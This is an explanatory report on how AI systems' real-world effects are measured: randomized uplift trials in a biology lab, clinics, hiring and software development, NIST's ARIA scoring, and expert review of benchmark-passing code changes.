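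The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They worked on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and leading language models, and 76 to use the internet without language models. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

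The main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was completing a sequence of three of the tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

Nine successes are too few to show that the models made no difference. If the control group's true rate was 6.6%, the interval is consistent with a rate between about 1.6% and 17% for people with language models, so the models could have greatly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised the ratio to 1.18. With five successes in the control group, the group with models would have needed about 13 for a significant difference at the 5% level.

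Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that language models would raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of 2.15. That ratio lies inside the interval, so the results don't rule out even the relative improvement the trial was designed to detect. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

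The trial does rule out a high success rate. With 4 successes among 77 people, the true rate for such novices, given these models and eight weeks, is probably between 2% and 13%. The plan assumed 40.4%, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27.0%. This helps a government estimate how many novices could complete the work with a model's help, but estimating how much the model adds to the danger requires the ratio, which remains very uncertain.

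After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. The estimate uses more of the data than the main outcome, but is still compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. The model assumes that results on one task are informative about the others, and the researchers chose it because the success rates had turned out so low.

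The difference was more consistent when partial progress was counted. At 21 of the 22 recorded steps, a larger share of the group with language models had reached that step. However, these 21 results aren't independent, because someone who gives up early on a task is missing from all its later steps.

Novices seem to benefit much more from AI on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This more than threefold increase is above the upper limit of 2.62 in the laboratory trial. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies also differ in ways other than whether the work was practical. But in the laboratory, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits Hong and colleagues' suggestion that watching a demonstration may teach practical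 skills better than reading text.

### Testing one application in three ways

In the medical trial, the researchers added simulated patients to see what a cheaper test would have found. NIST's ARIA 0.1 pilot made such comparisons part of its design. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organizations submitted seven applications for three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, a chatbot discusses a series without revealing the plot. In Meal Planner, it suggests meals that fit the user's diet, and in Pathfinder, it helps plan a trip. The scenarios stand in for more serious risks. A spoiler, for example, represents private or dangerous information.

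NIST tested the applications at three levels:

- Model testing uses fixed prompts. The meal planner got eight, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July.
- In red teaming, people might try to get the meal planner to suggest a forbidden ingredient.
- In field testing, people do an exercise with the application, such as planning a meal of their choice.

Seven annotators answered questions about 508 dialogues, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. The annotators had to make difficult judgements, and when deciding whether an application had broken its rules, they chose "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 cases.

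NIST turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, the Contextual Robustness Index, where a higher score means more risk. According to NIST's *ARIA Design Document*, the index measures whether an application remains robust and trustworthy across the settings where people might use it. NIST published three examples.

| | Pathfinder (application A) | TV Spoilers (application B) | Meal Planner (application C) |
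|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The meal planner seemed much riskier with fixed prompts than with people, while the opposite was true of the TV application. The meal planner's result may be due to its prompts, which include requests for the same hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, a user with nut allergies and a coeliac patient. One prompt specifies "the more raw, the better". Most people planning a meal for themselves probably make easier requests.

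### How the score combines annotators and users

In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) call the structure behind such a score a measurement tree. The data are at the bottom, and each point higher up summarises the points below it by a chosen rule. The rule affects the result. If one branch contains the values 1 and 3 and another contains 2 and 2, taking the mean at every point gives 2 at the top, while taking the maximum gives 3.

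The scores in all three of NIST's examples fit the following procedure, apart from small rounding differences:

1. Average the annotators' scores over all their questions.
2. Take the median of the users' scores on the questionnaire.
3. Average these two numbers to get the score for the testing level. Model testing has no users, so the annotators' average is the score.
4. Take the highest of the three levels as the overall score.

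In the TV application's field test, the annotators' average was 3.58. The five users' scores were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.00, so their median was 5.00. Averaging the two gives 4.29, which is the highest score of the three levels and therefore the overall score. If the users' mean (3.33) had been used instead of their median, the field testing score would have been 3.46, and the overall score would have been 3.55, the score from red teaming.

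The individual answers also change what the 4.29 means. The three scores of 5.00 came from users' middling marks for how helpful, complete and satisfying the application was. The 0.00 came from the question about whether it had revealed spoilers. So users reported that the application avoided spoilers, which is what the scenario was designed to test, even though they found it only moderately useful. A reader who saw only the higher "risk" score could easily conclude that it had revealed them.

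The TV application's rise from 2.29 in model testing to 4.29 in field testing isn't a like-for-like comparison either. On the five annotator questions that both levels share, its score rose only to 2.88. Two further annotator questions brought it to 3.58, and the users' answers brought it to 4.29. One of the two further annotator questions gave nearly the same score, 7.41 or 7.42, for all three applications, so it raised every field-testing score but hardly distinguished between the applications. The meal planner's fall is better supported, since its score dropped from 6.30 to 2.84 on the five shared questions.

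Taking the maximum at the end prevents a good result at one level from hiding a bad one at another, which is sensible if the score is meant as a warning. But the meal planner's overall score of 6.30 therefore comes entirely from the fixed prompts, and the results from people using the application had no effect on it.

NIST warns that comparisons across the table's columns aren't meaningful, because each column describes a different application doing a different task. The table therefore doesn't establish that the meal planner is more than twice as risky as the trip planner, though its figures seem to suggest this. Requests for undercooked hamburgers and requests for a bus to Baltimore differ in how likely they are to cause trouble, whichever application answers them. To compare two applications, an evaluator would have to give both the same task, the same questions and similar users. Even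 then, the score has no margin of error yet, so a difference of a point or two could be due to chance. Greenberg and colleagues therefore think that, for now, measurement trees are better suited to describing a system than to comparing it with others. NIST has continued with the approach and published a manual for planning such evaluations in September 2026.

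## Randomized trials in real workplaces and clinics

A company or clinic can randomize access to an AI system during ordinary work and measure an outcome it already cares about, such as how many hours a repair takes or whether a patient recovers. This gives the uplift, W − N, for people with a real job to do, whereas the participants in the medical trial were not ill and nobody needed the answers to the MMLU questions. A workplace or clinical trial usually can't measure the interaction loss, because the system doesn't also do the job alone.

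Random assignment matters as much here as in the laboratory. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a recruitment firm that let some job applicants choose between a human interviewer and an AI voice agent. The 78% who chose the AI had lower scores on language and analytical tests than those who chose a person. If the firm had compared only these two groups, it could have blamed the AI for differences that existed before the interviews. Other applicants were randomly assigned to a human or AI interviewer, so their results can show what the AI changed.

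### What to assign at random

An airline that wants to know whether an AI assistant helps its clerks could assign the assistant to requests, clerks, offices or customers.

| Unit | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Task | compares each worker with herself | lessons from one task carry over to the next |
| Worker | lets habits form | workers differ, and colleagues talk |
| Office or clinic | keeps the groups apart | there are few units, with different customers |
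| Customer | gives large numbers | the same staff may serve both groups |

If a clerk serves some travellers with the assistant and others without it, any fare rule she learns from it and remembers will also improve her unassisted work, and the trial will understate the benefit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 framework with 33 guidelines, therefore recommends choosing the unit of randomization according to how effects might spread. Larger units reduce this spillover but leave fewer independent comparisons. For example, a trial that randomizes 100 clerks has only 100 random assignments, even if those clerks serve 10,000 travellers.

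### Experienced programmers with the tools of early 2025

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, randomised individual tasks in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large projects with strict standards for new code. Each developer listed real work they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

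Fixing the tasks before the coin flip matters because AI can inflate other measures of output. A developer might write wordier code or split one job into two, which would increase the lines of code or the number of finished tasks without any more useful work. Becker and colleagues measured time instead:

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1,

where E is the average. The developers reported their own times, including time spent on corrections after another developer had reviewed the work. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, so S measures the effect of permission to use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

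Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and the result were:

| Basis | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' belief after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 (102 to 139) |

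Even after doing the work, the developers thought AI had saved them 20% of their time. Workers who are surveyed about how much time AI saves them could be making the same mistake.

The result also contrasts with an earlier experiment in which developers wrote a simple web server and finished 56% faster with AI. Their program had to pass a few automatic tests, and the models' training data probably included many similar programs. METR's developers already knew their projects well and had to satisfy human reviewers. The tasks, people and tools were all different, so the two results don't contradict each other.

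Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer for ten. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although METR gave them basic training. The developers also knew when they could use AI, which might have affected how they worked or reported their time. Becker and colleagues think such features of the experiment are unlikely to be the main cause of the slowdown, but they don't claim that AI slows down other programmers or that later models would slow down the developers in the study.

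### The tasks missing from the second trial

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The estimated change in time was −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new recruits (interval −15% to +9%).

Both intervals include no change, but METR distrusts the figures mainly because of which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept slower work.

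An invented example shows how withheld tasks bias the result. A developer has ten tasks. Six take two hours with or without AI, and the other four take five hours without AI and one hour with it.

| Tasks she submits | Total hours without AI | Total hours with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 32 | 16 | −50% |
| The six ordinary tasks and one of the others | 17 | 13 | −24% |
| Only the six ordinary tasks | 12 | 12 | 0% |

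The coin flip works in every row, so each estimate is correct for the tasks she submits. But if she withholds the four tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will show no benefit even though AI halves her total working time. The trial then loses external validity, and collecting more tasks in the same way won't fix that.

Dropping tasks after the coin flip causes a different problem. Some of METR's developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose the developer in the example submits all ten tasks but abandons whichever of the four slow ones she has to do without AI. Her finished tasks will average 2 hours without AI and 1.6 hours with it, an apparent saving of 20% instead of 50%. The two averages now come from different kinds of tasks, so the estimate loses internal validity, meaning it is wrong even for the tasks she submitted.

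METR concludes that the true time savings were probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much AI's effect had changed since the first trial. The first conclusion assumes that developers withheld the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. Developers' average forecast in the first trial was badly wrong, but they could still have known which tasks would benefit most. That seems plausible for a task they expect AI to cut from 20 hours to two.

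METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states more confidently that the new data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration". The two estimates alone don't establish this, so the claim also depends on the argument about missing tasks and on METR's interviews and surveys of developers.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which every developer gets a fixed task. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part because they would risk having to give up AI completely.

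### Time per task when several agents work at once

Some developers in the second trial also had trouble reporting their time, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. Suppose two tasks each take 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, each takes 10 minutes to instruct, 50 minutes to run and 10 minutes to check. The developer starts instructing one agent at 9:00 and another at 9:10, checks the first result at 10:00 and finishes checking the second at 10:20.

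| Measure | By hand | With two agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from start to finish, per task | 60 minutes | 70 minutes | +17% |
| Developer's own attention, per task | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | −67% |
| Time until both tasks are done | 120 minutes | 80 minutes | −33% |

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. A user waiting for one repair cares about the first, but an employer cares more about the third, or about the second if the developer can do something useful while she waits. The trial's measure is based on the assumption that a developer works on one task at a time, which would make the three figures roughly the same.

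Running agents side by side can also affect the comparison group. If a developer works on a task for which AI isn't allowed while waiting for an agent, she may have to interrupt that task to check the agent's work. AI then slows down a task that is supposed to show how long work takes without it. Measuring everything a developer finishes in a week would avoid this, but would require assigning AI by week or by developer. Researchers would also need a way to compare the value of different tasks, since some developers choose other kinds of work when they have agents.

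### A clinical assistant in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of academic training and a one-year internship treat most patients. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician writes it. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow if it has advice, and red if it has a warning that the clinician must view before continuing, though the clinician still makes every decision.

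*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a first rollout in 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave the assistant to half of the clinicians in each clinic. This was equivalent to pairing clinicians within a clinic and randomly choosing one from each pair. Some left before the rollout began, so 57 clinicians had the assistant and 49 did not. Together they saw almost 40,000 patients.

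Physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the assistant. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the assistant. For diagnosis, that is about one fewer error in every 18 visits. Pairs of raters often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. Their agreement on diagnosis was only 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so it doesn't explain the lower error rates in the group with the assistant.

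The results also depended on how Penda introduced the assistant. In the first month, treatment errors were 4.3% lower, and chance could explain the difference. Penda then made the assistant faster, coached clinicians and told them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The later 13% reduction is therefore the combined effect of the assistant and this campaign. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

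Fewer errors in the records don't necessarily mean healthier patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the assistant and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

A second trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), measured patients' health more carefully. A statistician randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in blocks of four, six or eight, 52 to the assistant and 51 to ordinary care. Clinicians stayed in the same group throughout, and patients belonged to their clinician's group. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms or an unplanned referral to hospital. Research assistants telephoned the patients, and physicians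 judged the reported failures without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the assistant group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the ordinary care group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. A ratio below 1 favours the assistant, so the adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 585 patients in the ordinary care group and 90 in the assistant group, while another had 24 and 329. The adjustment is sensible, but it makes the apparent benefit depend on a statistical model as well as on random assignment. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

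Experts again rated the clinical notes as better in the group with the assistant, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The effect on patients may have been unclear because about 98% avoided treatment failure even without the assistant, which left little room for improvement. Another possible explanation is that the assistant improved the written record more than the treatment itself. Correct use of antibiotics was no better in the group with the assistant, which fits the second explanation, but this comparison included too few patients to be conclusive.

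Clinicians also didn't follow much of the advice. In 1,000 cases with red warnings, reviewers judged about 92% of the assistant's responses to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%.

Spillover may also have reduced the difference. The trial began in the same network four days after the first rollout ended, so some clinicians in the ordinary care group had probably just spent weeks using the assistant. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with the assistant learned to avoid some mistakes before it warned them. If they remembered those lessons, patients in both groups would have benefited.

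*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compares two care plans for the same patient, which avoids differences between groups of clinicians. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a plan and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians who examined the same patients compared the plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common illnesses. This gave the physicians better information than a written record would. But because they also treated the patients, the patients' later health can't show which plan would have worked better.

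### Job interviews with a voice agent

In the hiring experiment, the AI conducted the whole interview instead of advising someone. The applicants sought entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines through PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm. After an initial screening, the experiment randomly assigned them to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review, reports 67,056 eligible applications, 53,660 of them in the first two groups. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, using the interview and a standardized test.

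Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, an increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. There is little sign that AI interviews led recruiters to hire unsuitable people by making them look better than they were, since those who accepted an offer after an AI interview were slightly more likely to start and to stay. In a later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that the hired workers' productivity didn't decline, though according to the review this evidence is narrower than the evidence on hiring.

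The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Its interviews had technical problems in 7% of cases, and another 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. But the AI interviews covered more of the required topics on average and produced more information that recruiters found relevant.

Recruiters judged applicants they had interviewed themselves in one group and applicants the AI had interviewed in the other, so the groups differed both in who asked the questions and in whether the evaluator had led the interview. Recruiters might be harsher after a tiring conversation, or might learn things from it that the recording doesn't show. To separate the effect of the interviewer from the effect of evaluating one's own interview, the firm could add a group in which one recruiter conducts the interview and another evaluates it.

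The same recruiters also saw applicants from both groups, so they could have learned better questions from the AI and used them in their own interviews. *Better Together* (2025), an experiment on AI interview reports, reduces this spillover by letting each recruiter see candidates from only one group, but an unusually generous recruiter can then make one group look better. The manager who conducts the final interview doesn't know which group a candidate is in.

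Another kind of spillover occurs when applicants compete for a fixed number of jobs, because an extra offer in one group means one fewer in the other. A trial could then find a large difference even if using the AI for everyone would fill no more jobs. This is less of a worry at PSG, where recruiters decided whether each applicant was good enough instead of ranking them.

### Claims about a system that has since changed

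The guidelines for randomized trials suggest reporting a result in a sentence that states who took part, what access they had, what changed, what the comparison was, and over which period. For METR's first trial, that sentence might be that allowing 16 experienced developers to use AI tools available between February and June 2025 increased the time they took on their own open-source tasks by an estimated 19%, compared with working without generative AI. A claim about programmers in general, or about the tools of 2026, needs more evidence.

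Under the guidelines, researchers should also treat a new causal claim as strong only if its p-value is below 0.005. If METR's interval is the usual 95% interval, it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, so the slowdown would count as suggestive. The threshold is a matter of judgement, and nobody has tested whether following these guidelines improves studies.

The guidelines recommend keeping the model version fixed so that it is clear what a trial tested. Agweyu and colleagues name a specific release of GPT-4o, while METR let its developers choose their tools, as they would at work. METR's result is therefore closer to ordinary practice, but it is an average over several systems and harder to connect with any one model.

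A trial's result remains true of the system it tested, but applying it to a replacement requires an assumption. A benefit should remain if the new system is at least as good at the job and people use it in the same way. A slowdown or a null result may not carry over even then, because a better system might help where the old one failed. Benchmarks that test both models on tasks like those in the trial can support the first part of the assumption, but supporting the second part requires including the people who use the system. At Penda, a new model might detect more genuine errors but also interrupt clinicians more often, and Penda's early tests suggested that clinicians start to ignore warnings when there are too many.

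## Expert judgement of work that passed an automatic test

A workplace trial can take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the system. Evaluators can answer a narrower question sooner by keeping a benchmark's tasks and the agent's finished work, and replacing only the judge. A person who would have to use the work, rather than a program, decides whether it is good enough. For example, a researcher could judge an agent-written paper on a question she has studied. Because the work is the same, any difference between the person's verdict and the program's comes from the change of judge.

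### What SWE-bench Verified counts as success

The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source software projects. The agent gets a report and the project's code from before the fix, and edits the code. As Epoch AI explains, a program then runs tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped select the tasks, with three checking each one for unclear reports and unsuitable tests.

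In a real project, the developers responsible for the code, called maintainers, read each proposed change before they accept it. As well as passing the tests, the code has to be readable, follow the project's conventions and not break anything the tests don't cover.

### Four maintainers and 296 changes

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers of three of these projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by AI, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests. Five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the changes for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them who had written each change, and asked them not to penalise missing tests because nobody had properly instructed the agents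 to write any.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's result by this baseline:

adjusted acceptance = share of tasks with an accepted change / 0.68

A model whose changes are accepted on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. The automatic score needs no adjustment because all the human-written changes pass the tests. On average, acceptance was 34.9 points below the automatic score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. These two gaps imply the following averages.

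| Measure | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Change passes the automatic tests | 57.6% |
| Maintainers accept the change | 22.7% |
| Maintainers accept the change, adjusted | 33.4% |

METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes even after the adjustment. These averages imply a rejection rate of 42% with the adjustment and 61% without it.

The adjustment assumes that every rejection of a human-written change is noise and that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, the share of passing changes that were truly good would be 51% instead of 58%. The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 human-written changes. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which alone would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's standard error of 2.7 points does not include this uncertainty. The maintainers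 may also have recognised some human-written changes, since these are already part of their projects. If so, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

### Faults, style and the ranking of models

The maintainers rejected some changes for their style and others for faults the tests had missed, such as breaking other code or not fixing the reported problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its passing changes didn't work properly. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

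METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person.

| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
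| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these horizons are unstable because the tasks don't vary enough in length, so the exact order is uncertain. But the table shows why a buyer can't assume that stricter judges would lower every model's score equally.

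The result also depends on who reviews the work. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the study can't show whether pytest has stricter standards or simply had a stricter reviewer.

METR's main caveat is that the agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. An agent might easily fix poor naming or duplicated code once a reviewer pointed it out, so METR doesn't claim that the gap reflects a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The gap is most relevant to someone who wants to use an agent's first attempt unchanged.

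The models are also old now. In The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argues that even a tenfold gap closes quickly if capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, the maintainers' figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would rise from 8 to 50 minutes in about 8 to 16 months. But the figure from automatic tests would presumably rise too, so readers might still have to discount a new benchmark score. METR found only weak evidence that the gap was growing.

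### The smaller comparison of August 2025

METR's *Research Update* (2025) had made a similar comparison using 18 tasks from its first trial with developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready for the project to use without substantial extra work.

Only four of the 15 changes had passed the tests. None of the four was acceptable, but with so few cases the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 60%. The faults are more informative. All four changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing change acceptable, about a third of the time the original developers took for the whole task.

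The 2026 study uses real maintainers, more tasks, five models and a human baseline. Its test is also easier. The human-written solutions averaged about 17 changed lines, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study, and the maintainers ignored missing tests. The rise from no accepted changes to some therefore doesn't show that agents improved.

### Correct work that the tests reject

METR's main analysis assumed that the maintainers would reject every change that failed the automatic tests. Before the adjustment, replacing the tests' verdicts with the maintainers' could therefore only lower a model's score. Suppose that 40 of 100 changes are good, and that the tests pass 30 of these and 20 bad ones. The automatic score is 50%. A maintainer who reviews only the passing changes accepts 30, so the automatic score seems 20 points too high, although it is only 10 points above the true 40%.

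To check whether the tests reject valid changes, METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problem reports. The tests had rejected a valid change for only one report. This suggests that such errors are uncommon, but METR didn't choose the changes at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

Wrong verdicts may be much more common in other benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench with longer tasks, are broken. Some tests demand details missing from the instructions, which lowers scores, while others check too little and let incomplete work pass. The top score is 80.3%, higher than the roughly 70% of tasks that aren't broken, so at least one model must pass some of the broken ones. A roughly correct score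 may therefore still include many wrong verdicts on individual tasks.

OpenAI found that SWE-bench Verified no longer gave a meaningful signal and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but it has now withdrawn that recommendation. Epoch AI once estimated that 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified had errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Two tests that use human judges from the start

Automatic tests may not exist for work such as a slide deck or an advertisement. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, and the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, therefore have people compare the AI's work with a professional's. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote GDPval's tasks based on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) bought most of their projects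 from freelancers, along with the client's instructions and the work the freelancer had delivered.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 from 44 occupations; experts graded 220 | 240 projects in 23 categories of freelance work |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Judges | experts in the same occupation | three evaluators per project, by majority |
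| Standard | better than, equal to or worse than the professional's work | as good as the professional's work and acceptable to a reasonable client |
| Time per judgement | over an hour | 11.4 minutes on average |
| Best result in October 2025 | 47.6% wins or ties (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval and scored 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. The tasks probably explain much of this difference. GDPval's tasks come with full instructions and often require documents, spreadsheets or slides. The index includes animation, architecture and 3D design, where good writing can't make up for errors such as a floor plan that doesn't match the client's sketch.

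When other experts reviewed the GDPval tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a professional, they rated about 29% of its results as bad or catastrophic and 23% as better than the professional's. They most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. GDPval's win rate therefore doesn't measure the share of tasks a model can do well enough for an employer who only needs usable work.

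Judging the work also uses up much of the time that AI saves. Professionals needed 404 minutes on average for the graded tasks, GPT-5 needed less than 5, and an expert took 109 minutes to judge GPT-5's result. If the expert keeps the 39% that win and does the rest from scratch, the average time is

5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

or 11% less than without AI. The saving would be larger if the expert accepted weaker but usable work, or corrected it instead of starting again.

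The newest results for the Remote Labor Index are much higher than the earlier 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (Import AI (2026) gave the top figure as 16.1% in July.) But the agents also had better scaffolds, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work, so the increase isn't due to the models alone.

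Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful as scores on both tests rise. But they say even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, excludes projects that require talking with the client.

### Taste and recognisable style

Experts in the same occupation often disagree about how good a piece of work is. On GDPval, two experts agreed 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when one chose a winner and the other a tie. The Remote Labor Index reports 94.4% agreement, but almost all the work failed, and two evaluators who approved 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. When evaluators instead judged which of two AI results was better or closer to completing the project, or called them equal, they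 agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less often on whether to accept AI work as it becomes more complex.

They had first tried detailed checklists, which would probably make judgements more consistent. But a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, so they asked for an overall verdict instead.

GDPval's experts didn't see which model had produced a result, but they could sometimes guess from the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert who dislikes AI writing could mark down good work for its style. Patwardhan and colleagues left the style unchanged because it was part of what they were testing.

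### Replacing the experts with a model

Since expert judgement is slow and expensive, OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 to compare GDPval results. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less than experts agreed with one another, but agreement was lower for work by OpenAI's own stronger models, perhaps because models tend to prefer their own answers. The grader can't use the internet or run code in most programming languages, so OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 tasks as unsuitable for it.

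GDPval-AA, a version run by the company Artificial Analysis, uses a language model as the grader and compares models with one another instead of with professionals. Artificial Analysis (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on the second version of this test. On the usual Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into ratings, this gap means that Sol's work would win about 56% of comparisons between the two. It doesn't show whether either model would do better work than an experienced accountant.

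The Center for AI Safety tested a model judge on the Remote Labor Index. The judge was an agent that could open the files in professional software. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it approved about as much of four earlier models' work as people had, then used it to judge the work of two new models.

| Work judged | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
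| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

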